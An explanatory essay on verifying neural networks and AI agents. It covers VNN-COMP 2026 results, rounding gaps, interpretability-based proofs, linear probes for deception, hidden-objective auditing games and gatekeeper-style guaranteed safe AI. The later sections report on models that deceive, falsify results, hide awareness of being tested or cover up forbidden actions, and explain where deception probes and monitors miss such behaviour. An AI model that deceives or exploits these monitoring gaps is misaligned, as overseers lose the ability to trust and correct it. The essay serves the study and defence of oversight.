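Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 teams entered 13 tools. The organisers ran the tools on rented machines of equal cost and set a time limit for each task, often around 100 seconds. A tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, scored zero if it reached no answer, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The main track had 3,373 tasks in 24 groups, up from 16 groups a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

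The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the main tasks, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also solved all 245 tasks in an extended track. A baseline tool that computes straight-line bounds but never splits solved 46% of the main tasks, with 544 proofs. It ran without a graphics processor, so splitting may not account for the whole difference. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 tasks. Wehbe and Bak created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

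The 94% covers only tasks that researchers proposed themselves, and some of them removed tasks that were too easy. It therefore doesn't measure the chance that a tool can verify any given network. Nearly a third of the main tasks concern one kind of very small text classifier, and without them the winner's share falls to 91%. Results varied greatly between groups of tasks, as the winner's record on five of them shows.

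| Task group | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

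The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks convert five numbers describing the state of the aircraft into advice on whether and how to turn. When researchers first set the tasks of verifying properties of these networks, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 tasks with a limit of about two minutes per task. The properties cover whole ranges of flight situations, so a proof also applies to encounters that nobody has recorded.

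The proofs about images cover much less, because each applies only to one photograph and its near copies. To describe a classifier as a whole, researchers report the share of test photographs for which a tool can prove that the label is right and stays right under small changes. Like any other test result, that share depends on the sample being representative.

### Why parameter count misleads

The tools proved every property tested on the 138-million-parameter classifier but only 123 of 200 properties of transformers about two thousand times smaller. One reason is that the difficulty depends on how many units are undecided, meaning they could fall on either side of zero, and that depends partly on how much the input is allowed to change. The tasks for the large classifier allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all of them. If the changes are small enough, nearly every unit stays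 on the same side of zero, and the network behaves almost like a single linear formula, whatever its size.

The number of inputs matters too. Five tools solved every task in a group that includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The tasks for the drone controller, which has 275 parameters, were much harder. They require proving that the controller brings the drone towards a stable state from anywhere in a ring-shaped region, and only alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck completed any of these proofs.

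Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. Li and Nguyen built a tool, ReluSplitter, that rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its units are undecided. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this lowers their accuracy. Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way for the 2026 competition. One of them labels 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, and alpha-beta-CROWN could prove robustness to changes of up to 2 on the 255-point scale for 66.0% of the photographs. For changes of up to 8, the corresponding classifier labels only 57.2% correctly, and robustness could be proved for only 35.5%. Even with these networks and 1,000 seconds per task, alpha-beta-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 tasks.

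### When a tool reports a proof

The competition counts a tool's answer as a "proof" without requiring anything that another program could check. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports that no counterexample exists if all the outputs it finds meet the condition. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. They are behavioural evidence, yet they earned full marks on two groups of tasks with few inputs.

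The competition's organisers usually discover a wrong proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample, so one group of tasks contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. The designers of the vision transformer group did the opposite and removed nearly every image for which they could find a counterexample. A tool that wrongly reported a proof for every task in that group would probably lose no points. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks in the group, 77 more than the winner, and the competition has no way to tell whether the extra proofs are right.

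Requiring proofs that a separate program can check would remove most of this doubt. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built an independent checker for the proofs of one verifier, Marabou. With such a checker, a bug in the large, heavily optimised search program can waste time but cannot get a false claim accepted, so users need to trust only the checker and what it depends on. Ladner and colleagues list making proofs mandatory as a long-term goal for the competition.

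### The rounding gap

A correct proof may still not hold for the network that a company runs. Many verification methods treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Rounding makes the order of operations matter. In the common 32-bit format, 100 million plus 1 rounds to 100 million, so subtracting 100 million then gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Processors and software libraries add up a layer's terms in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

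The organisers changed the rules in 2026 to deal with this gap. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove the exact claim, another could find a counterexample slightly outside X, and both could count as correct. Under the new rules, the input must lie exactly within X, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output clearly breaks the condition, the counterexample refutes any proof reported by another tool. If the output comes within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that found the input still receives its points, but the result cannot refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference environment also rounds, so the verdict in the closest cases depends on the software.

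A safety margin often makes rounding errors harmless. In the two-unit example, the bound of 1 is too far below 1.5 for rounding to make up the difference, but a claim that y is at most 1 has no margin. Some tools, such as PyRAT, can include rounding errors in their bounds. Some researchers want to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding, instead of an idealised version. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of neural-network code for testing tools that do this, from single operations to whole networks, each with a known correct verdict.

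### What a language-model agent adds

If the company wanted a proof of this kind about the network in its server agent, the network's size would be an immediate problem. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing a network down in a proof assistant, a program for building machine-checked proofs, may crash it, and that even small networks have tens of millions of parameters. Networks can also use many types of operation, and PyTorch, a common toolkit for building them, has more than 3,500. Specialised verifiers cope better than proof assistants, and they can handle larger networks than they once could. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) already described successes with up to a million neurons, mostly in verifying robustness on images.

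Language models are transformers, which rely on attention layers. For each position in a text, such a layer scores the positions up to that point, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. The conversion, called softmax, makes every weight depend on every score. If there are two scores, each between 0 and 1, then each weight lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. Interval arithmetic puts the sum of the two weights between 0.54 and 1.46, although it is always exactly 1. This is the same loss of information as in the two-unit example, and it recurs in every attention layer.

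The competition's transformers are small partly for this reason. Their designers cut them to two or three layers and replaced one standard operation with an easier one, and the networks label only about 60% of their test photographs correctly. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) seeks tighter bounds for softmax, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) aims for more precise results on transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which presents a method for making claims about a model's internal workings, also has to approximate softmax before it can approach GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

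Text is also harder to describe than images. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens. In the worst case, a verifier that can only run the model and look at its output would have to try them all. One small photograph has far more near copies than that, but a simple range for each colour value describes them all, and the tools can calculate with ranges instead of trying each copy. No equally simple description covers "every log entry that means roughly this", and adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

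The competition's text tasks avoid this difficulty by verifying only a small part of the system. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, the coordinates of a point, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters sorts the points into two classes. One of the classifiers detects when users ask whether they are talking to a robot. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, took the smallest box containing the resulting points, and asked for a proof that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 1,080 tasks, proving the property in 418 and finding counterexamples in 662.

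These proofs cover the classifier but not the language model that supplies its input. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. The designers suggest using verified classifiers to screen the input to larger systems, which is realistic but leaves the larger systems unverified.

The server agent also acts over many steps. VNN-COMP tasks mostly concern a single pass through a network, whereas a language model runs once for every token it writes and takes its earlier output as input. The agent also reads the results of its commands. If the bounds doubled in width at each pass, they would be about a million times wider after twenty passes. In ARCH-COMP 2026, a related competition, Sasaki and colleagues compare tools on networks that control a system and so influence their own later inputs.

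Verifiers can avoid this growth for some controllers. If a verifier proves that every state in a safe region leads to another state in that region after one step, a system that starts there stays there for any number of steps. One group of VNN-COMP tasks requires such proofs for control problems with two to six state variables, and alpha-beta-CROWN solved all twelve. Proving the same about the server agent would require a mathematical description of the servers' possible states and of what each command does to them.

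Faster computers and better methods might overcome many of these obstacles, but they would not supply the mathematical definition of "harmful" that a verifier needs before it can check for harm. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a workshop report, notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because they typically have no mathematical form. Verification does better when a property can be expressed mathematically. For example, one group of VNN-COMP tasks concerns networks that predict power grid settings, and engineers have equations for the limits those settings must respect. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 tasks in this group.

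For the server agent, the company could list forbidden texts, such as delete commands, but no list would cover every harmful command. Another option is to let a second network define the property, as one group of VNN-COMP tasks already does. In these tasks, a network generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance. No formula gives the distance of a vehicle in a picture, so a second network estimates it, and the proof is about that estimate. Similarly, one could attach a classifier for harmful commands to a language model and try to prove that the classifier never raises an alarm. Even if the proof succeeded, it would establish safety only if the classifier never missed a harmful command, which cannot be proved without a formula that defines harmful commands.

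### Attempts to bring language models within reach

Several projects in 2026 pursued narrower, mathematically tractable claims about language models instead of general safety. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) works on bounds for the probability of rare unsafe events. According to the paper, earlier methods for studying rare behaviour in neural networks give only empirical estimates, with no guarantee of accuracy. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) extends interval methods to inputs with no fixed length.

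Agarwal and colleagues try to replace the transformer with a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. A weighted automaton is a simple machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text one symbol at a time. Each move between states has a number attached. To compute its output, the machine multiplies the numbers along each path through the states and adds up the results. Computer scientists have long had methods for comparing such machines and checking their properties.

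The conversion starts from a transformer with one attention layer. Agarwal and colleagues first show that a network that reads the text in order can reproduce the attention calculation by keeping running totals. They then build a table of the model's outputs, with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. If the table is regular enough (in mathematical terms, if it has low rank), a small automaton can reproduce it. Otherwise the automaton approximates it, with an error that depends on how much of the table's structure it leaves out.

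The table quickly becomes too large. With an alphabet of two symbols and pieces of up to ten symbols, it has 2,047 rows and about four million entries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and pieces of only two tokens, it has about 2.5 billion rows and more than 10^18 entries. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on real transformers and expect any approach that tries to capture a transformer's full output distribution to face a similar trade-off.

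They also propose a statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as a known automaton. It needs only samples from the model, so it would work on a commercial model whose parameters are secret. But a model that passes could still cause harm in rare cases. If the test allows a total difference of 0.01 between the two sets of probabilities, up to 0.5% of the model's outputs could be ones that the automaton never produces. Because the test relies on samples, it also has the usual weaknesses of behavioural evidence.

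In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) work with short programs in C-RASP, a language researchers designed to express what transformers can learn. The programs mainly count things. To check whether brackets match, for example, a program counts the opening and closing brackets so far at each position. It accepts the text if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the final counts are equal.

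Jiang and colleagues translate these programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software that already has strong verification tools. The tools can prove, for texts of every length, that two programs accept the same texts or that one accepts only texts the other accepts. No algorithm can settle such questions for every program, so the tools sometimes fail.

In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave their system a correct program for each of 18 simple formal languages, such as matched brackets or strings with more a's than b's. The system had to find a smaller program and prove it equivalent. Whenever a candidate failed, the verifier supplied a string on which the two programs gave different results, and the search used it as a new example. Within the 300-second limit, the system succeeded for 15 of the 18 languages.

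This goes beyond competition tasks that fix the size of the input, but the system learns its programs from examples rather than extracting them from a trained transformer. Jiang and colleagues note that existing translations start only from certain idealised transformers. To apply such a proof to the server agent, somebody would have to find a program that describes the agent's network and then prove that the program matches the network on every text the agent might read.

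## Evidence from inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability could make proofs about neural networks much shorter, because understanding how a network works may leave far fewer cases to check. Even when nobody can find a proof, a network's activations (the numbers its layers pass to one another) may provide evidence missing from its behaviour. For example, they may contain traces of an objective that the model hides from testers.

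### How an explanation shortens a proof

Suppose a network receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64^4, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Someone who knows nothing about the network's workings can measure its accuracy exactly by running it on all of them. That is feasible for four numbers, but each extra number multiplies the number of inputs by 64.

Suppose someone discovers that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. A proof then has to show that attention rises with the size of the number, that the network copies each number correctly, and that nothing else in the network is strong enough to change the answer. This requires checking only 64 single numbers and 4,096 ordered pairs.

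Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers, each trained from a different random starting point. Each has one attention layer and about 8,300 parameters, and on average they answer correctly 99.92% of the time. They all work roughly as described. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. With the input 60, 59, 59, 59, the 60 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 59s share the rest, so the model should still answer 60, but by a narrow margin.

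A proof in this experiment has two parts. The first is a general theorem that a certain calculation on a network's weights never gives a figure higher than the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one particular network. The record is much longer than the theorem, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They devised 102 such calculations and ran them on all 151 networks. Three of the calculations show the trade-off.

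| Calculation | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The cubic calculation relies on the fact that an attention layer outputs a weighted average. For example, if the network answers correctly on 60, 12, 12, 7, on 60, 35, 35, 7 and on a few similar inputs, it must also answer correctly on 60, 12, 35, 7. The calculation therefore checks only inputs with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. The number of such combinations is on the order of 64 cubed instead of 64 to the fourth power. The order of the numbers hardly affects these networks, so the calculation assumes the least favourable order instead of trying each one.

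The sub-cubic calculation cannot list all the combinations of three values, so it groups all the numbers well below the largest and treats the input as if it contained whichever of them does the most harm. It also finds the worst case for each part of the network separately and adds these up, even if no single input could cause them all. The same loss of information made interval arithmetic too loose for the two-unit network. Gross and colleagues recover some of this information by moving the predictable portion of one part into another before they take the worst cases. Without that step, the bound falls from 70% to 35%.

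The networks are the same in every row of the table, so a proved accuracy of 70% means that the calculation could not rule out failure on the other 30% of inputs, not that the networks fail on them. For a task like this one, a slightly loose bound may be good enough. It would be much less useful for the server agent, because a proof that the agent handles at least 95% of incidents safely would still hold if it deleted the database in the other 5%.

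The looseness of a bound is evidence about the explanation behind it. Interpretability researchers usually test an explanation by removing the parts of the network that it leaves out and checking that the behaviour remains. A proof is a stricter test because it must assume those parts take the worst possible values. In the experiment, the bounds were tighter for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. The steps that Gross and colleagues could not shorten, such as checking the copying, also seemed to be the ones they understood least.

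### Errors that a proof must assume will add up

The simple pattern accounts for nearly all of how attention is distributed in these networks. By one measure, it is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest pattern. But the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. When Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix with a simple approximation, their proof had to hold even if the small errors in each one combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof established almost nothing about accuracy.

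As a simpler case, suppose an explanation leaves 10,000 small errors, each of which can shift a result up or down by 0.01. If the directions are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1, because the total grows with the square root of the number of errors. If they all shift the result the same way, the total is 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show that the errors partly cancel.

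The errors in a real network usually don't line up, but Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation for this. If they are right, faster computers and better tools for finding patterns will not be enough to make proofs about large networks short, because the remaining errors have no pattern to find. The researchers suggest that future work might settle for estimates of how errors typically combine. Such an estimate could be very useful, but it would not rule out the rare input on which the errors do line up, and an attacker might search for that input.

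### Larger networks and narrower claims

Researchers applied similar ideas to much larger networks in 2026, mostly by proving less about them. Several worked with circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that are each supposed to account for one behaviour.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) began with a transformer of about 8,000 parameters that chooses the right closing quotation mark or bracket. Somani used a solver, a program that either finds a counterexample to a claim or proves that none exists, to check four claims about each circuit. The claims were that the circuit gives the right answer on every input in a fixed list, that each of its connections matters for at least one input, that irrelevant changes to the text do not affect its answer, and that small changes to the numbers in the final layer do not affect it either.

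Somani then moved to a network the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and found that small circuits taken from it were nearly exact but failed on some new inputs. Somani therefore removed the network's normalisation steps, replaced some attention heads (the units in an attention layer that each compute their own set of weights) with short programs that can be checked by hand, and retrained only the numbers attached to those programs. In the new network, a circuit with three connections passed all four checks on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. For the very similar task of closing brackets, the only exact circuit kept all 144 attention heads, so it simplified very little.

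Somani stresses that the proof covers only the rebuilt network and those 1,280 prompts. One could check the answers to so few prompts by running the circuit. The solver also proves the claim about small changes to the final layer, which running the circuit could not do because there are infinitely many such changes. Somani also found a problem with building understandable parts into a model. When Somani installed a program in the small transformer and retrained the network freely, it recovered its performance by bypassing the program. A proof about the program would still have been correct, but the program no longer controlled the network's behaviour.

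Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether a circuit matches the full network throughout a region of inputs. They joined the network and the circuit into one network that feeds both the same input, and used alpha-beta-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs. To find a circuit, they started with the whole network and removed parts one at a time, keeping each removal only if the bound stayed within a set tolerance. On four standard image benchmarks, circuits found by the usual method of checking sample inputs matched the network throughout the region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The circuits found using the bound matched in all cases and were only slightly larger, but finding each one took 3 to 50 minutes, compared with less than a second for the usual method.

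Even a circuit that matches perfectly can mislead if it contains parts that explain nothing. Suppose a network combines signals A, B and B again so that the two Bs cancel. Removing either B changes the output, so a search that removes one part at a time keeps both, even though removing both would leave the output unchanged. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this problem under certain conditions.

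The largest network in this group of studies is GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* presents a method for certifying that a single attention head keeps giving the most weight to the same word when the numbers that represent the words change slightly. Earlier researchers had assigned two heads in GPT-2 small the same job of spotting repeated names. The method certified that one of them kept its target under small changes in all 60 test sentences, but it could certify the other in only one. This difference was not visible from the original sentences alone. On GPT-2 medium, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes for each. A search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases, so many of the uncertified cases may be stable too.

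These certificates guarantee less than their name suggests. They cover only changes of at most a few per cent of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certified region around a sentence contains no other sentence. Beyond the first layer, the method also estimates part of its error by sampling and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. This is sensible engineering, but it does not prove that the certificate holds.

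### When a paraphrase changes the explanation

Most explanations of large language models describe the model indirectly. A single unit often responds to several apparently unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to translate the model's activations into a short list of active features. Each feature gets a label that summarises the texts that activate it, and an auditor reads these labels.

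Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable these lists are. In one example, the most active features for a sentence about growing a pathogen related to "culture" in the biological sense, and an auditor would have blocked the request. After a slight rewording, the most active features related to workplace culture, and the same auditor would have allowed it.

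The researchers repeated the comparison on five families of models with up to two billion parameters. In the least stable layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym preserved roughly 8 of the 20 most active features from its autoencoder, and rephrasing the whole sentence preserved about 2. Gemma 2 was more stable, preserving roughly 15 features after a synonym swap and 10 after a full rephrasing. These figures cover only the rewordings they tried, so an attacker might find some that preserve fewer features.

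To get a guarantee, Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound the difference between the activations and the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, for every point in a region that covers many synonyms. Retraining the autoencoder to reduce this bound made it about 90% smaller. Even so, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features provably survived every change in the region. The autoencoder may not be the cause, since GPT-2 itself changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the mildest paraphrases, and an accurate explanation has to change when the model's computation does.

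The verifier could not follow the region of inputs through the whole of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff built a separate region for each layer from sampled activations. Each guarantee therefore applies to only one layer and does not show that a safe-looking list of features there implies safe behaviour at the output.

### Probes for deception

Most of the internal evidence that developers use in practice involves no proof at all. The simplest tool is the linear probe. Researchers run a model on texts that they have labelled honest or deceptive and record the activations h at some layer. They then look for a list of weights w and a constant b such that the score

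s = w·h + b

is high for the deceptive texts and low for the honest ones. The model itself stays unchanged. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a version that fits a separate probe at each of six layers. Since computing a score takes only one multiplication for each number in h, a company could afford to run a probe on everything its model writes.

Seth and Sankarapu cite an early success, a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes separated honest from strategically deceptive answers with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure and perfect discrimination scores 1. Li and colleagues used the same measure to test how well models recognise tests. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest answers, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones.

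A false alarm rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms for every million honest answers. If there are also 100 deceptive answers, the probe catches between 95 and 99 of them, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. A company could still use such a probe to choose which answers deserve a slower and more expensive check, but shutting down the server agent at every alarm would also stop a great deal of honest work.

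Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it can also lose most of the detections. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for agents that falsify their results had an AUROC of 0.979. With a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the jobs in which an agent had falsified something. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. Both results are possible because AUROC averages over all thresholds. If most deceptive jobs score higher than 97% of neutral turns but lower than the top 1%, the AUROC will be high, but a strict threshold will still miss them. The false alarm rate also applies to each turn, so even at the 1% rate, a job of 100 neutral turns would set off one false alarm on average.

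In this test, *AgentDecept* used a probe to judge agents running on Google's Gemini. The probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model read the record of each job. It could therefore detect only what the record revealed. A probe on the agent's own activations might do better, but outside evaluators often lack access to them.

A more serious problem is that the examples used to fit a probe may not resemble the deception that matters. Researchers can easily produce lies by instructing a model to lie, but a model might instead learn to deceive because its training happened to reward deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a result by Taufeeque and colleagues, who tested probes on unfamiliar subjects after this kind of training. Across four models, the average AUROC fell to 0.376, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. On average, the probes rated deceptive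 answers as more honest than honest ones. The training had not targeted the probes, so the models had not learned to evade them.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* offers a more hopeful account of such failures, in which the activations still contain information about the true answer but the probe detects something else. When a model answers truthfully, the true answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe fitted only on truthful answers may have learned to detect either one. If it detects the answer the model is about to give, it will label every lie as true. Probes fitted on a mixture of truthful and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000 in the final layer, where probes fitted only on truthful answers had scored close to zero. This held even for a model that had learned from rewards to answer falsely on every trial that counted.

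However, training a probe of the better kind requires correctly labeled examples of the model deceiving, and there are none for a hidden objective that nobody has yet observed. An alarm from a probe can be a good reason to investigate an agent or suspend its permissions, but the absence of an alarm is a much weaker reason for extending those permissions, because nobody knows how often the probe would miss the kind of deception that matters.

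### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can estimate how often an investigation would miss a hidden objective by planting one. In a blind auditing game that Seth and Sankarapu describe, one group of researchers gave a model a hidden objective, and other teams tried to discover it. The teams with interpretability tools did substantially better than a team that had no access to the training data. This is encouraging, but it is unclear how much of their success came from the tools rather than the data.

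Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer with a newer method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in ordinary language and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. They then gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and they could succeed even without the model's training data.

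Anthropic also used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down. Because the descriptions are easy to read, they are easy to trust too much. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not require a description to be true as a reader would understand it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods.

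Investigators can also look for changes in the weights. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. This comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that had been deliberately hidden during retraining. The paper also examines models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. These models answer questions on the subject less well, so they seem to have lost the knowledge when tested on their behaviour. But most of the methods tested appear to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. This matters to a company deciding what to let a model do, because someone may be able to recover hidden knowledge.

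Auditing games could help estimate the share of unsafe models that pass, which the testers in the earlier table had to guess. But planted objectives may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident during training. Players in a game may also search harder because they know there is something to find.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the best known, was to explain fully how neural networks work by breaking them down into understandable components and describing how these produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that the team had shifted substantially over the previous year and now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

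A complete account has proved difficult, while the need for partial answers has grown. Developers catch many problems by reading what a model writes, including its reasoning. Lindsey expects this to work less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also has incidents to explain. Its models and others have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

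Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, it described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering towards practical problems where it could measure progress.

Some researchers think full understanding is closer than these decisions suggest. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its early evidence. One neuron in an early image model became active for cats' faces and also for car fronts, and many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata blames much of the confusion on weak tools and flaws in the early networks' architecture, and says researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*,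 support this view with evidence that people can describe neurons in language models concisely and predict when they will fire. Both works come from the interpretability company Goodfire.

If Cammarata is right, researchers may be able to study models directly, without a second network that can misrepresent them. That would remove one of the problems that Ladner and Althoff found, but it would not by itself produce proofs. Even if researchers understood most neurons, a proof would have to hold when the rest behaved in the worst possible way. A hidden objective might also depend on how thousands of neurons work together, even if each one has a clear description.

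Anthropic's team has had more success with translating activations into words. Besides autoencoders that describe an activation in sentences, it uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in a layer's activations would affect what the model writes next. This shows which concepts the layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations on its models in everyday use, but according to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

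## Safety guarantees that depend on a model of the world

Even a complete understanding of the server agent's neural network would not show whether a restart would ruin the payroll records. Predicting that requires a model of the world, and any guarantee depends on the model's accuracy.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call such approaches "guaranteed safe AI". Each combines a world model, a specification and a verifier, which checks whether the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where it cannot be exact, should allow for too many outcomes instead of too few.

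A world model takes the present state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because some probabilities are known and others aren't. If a certain make of disk fails in one restart out of 10,000, the model can use that probability. If nobody knows how likely an engineer is to be making a backup at 3:47, the model can allow for both cases without assigning a probability to either. The verifier must then show that the action is acceptable in both. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable.

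The name covers a wide range of methods. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the claim holds in every possible world |
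| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proven bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier can stop after a limited time and report how much it has not covered, and a level 9 verifier proves a bound on the probability of failure. The top level for world models has no model. It applies to claims such as "this filter never passes a delete command", which are true whatever the rest of the world is like. A claim that the website will stay up depends on the rest of the world, so it needs a model.

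### One restart, from proposal to execution

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme proposes putting a gatekeeper between an AI agent and the world. The gatekeeper would let an action through only if there is adequate evidence, ideally a proof, that the action meets the specification.

Suppose that at 3:47 the server agent proposes restarting a server that is short of memory. The company's specification requires that no running program lose data and that the probability of the action taking the website down be at most 0.1%. According to the world model, payroll may start at any time between 3:30 and 4:00, but the model gives no probabilities for when, so the verifier must consider the case in which payroll is writing to the disk. In that case the restart would ruin the records, so the gatekeeper blocks it.

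The agent then proposes a longer plan: pause payroll, wait for its last write to finish, and restart. In the model, this plan loses no data whether or not payroll has started, so the only remaining check is whether the website stays up. The model predicts that the restart will leave a backlog of 10 batches of requests. Each step after that adds a batch with probability 1/3 or clears one with probability 2/3. The website goes down if the backlog reaches 20 batches, and the danger is over if it reaches zero first.

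The backlog could rise and fall in endlessly many ways, so the verifier cannot check them one by one. Instead, an AI system searches for a certificate, a piece of mathematics that is hard to find but easy to check. Here it could be a score of 2^(k−20) for a backlog of k batches. A small checking program confirms that the score is never negative, that it equals 1 when the website goes down, and that on average it does not rise from one step to the next:

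(1/3) × 2^(k+1−20) + (2/3) × 2^(k−1−20) = 2^(k−20).

By a general theorem, the probability of ever reaching a score of 1 is then at most the starting score. If the score reached 1 more often than that, its average would have to rise. With 10 batches, the starting score is 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, which is just under 0.1%, so the gatekeeper allows the restart. With 11 batches, the bound would be about 0.2%, and the gatekeeper would block it.

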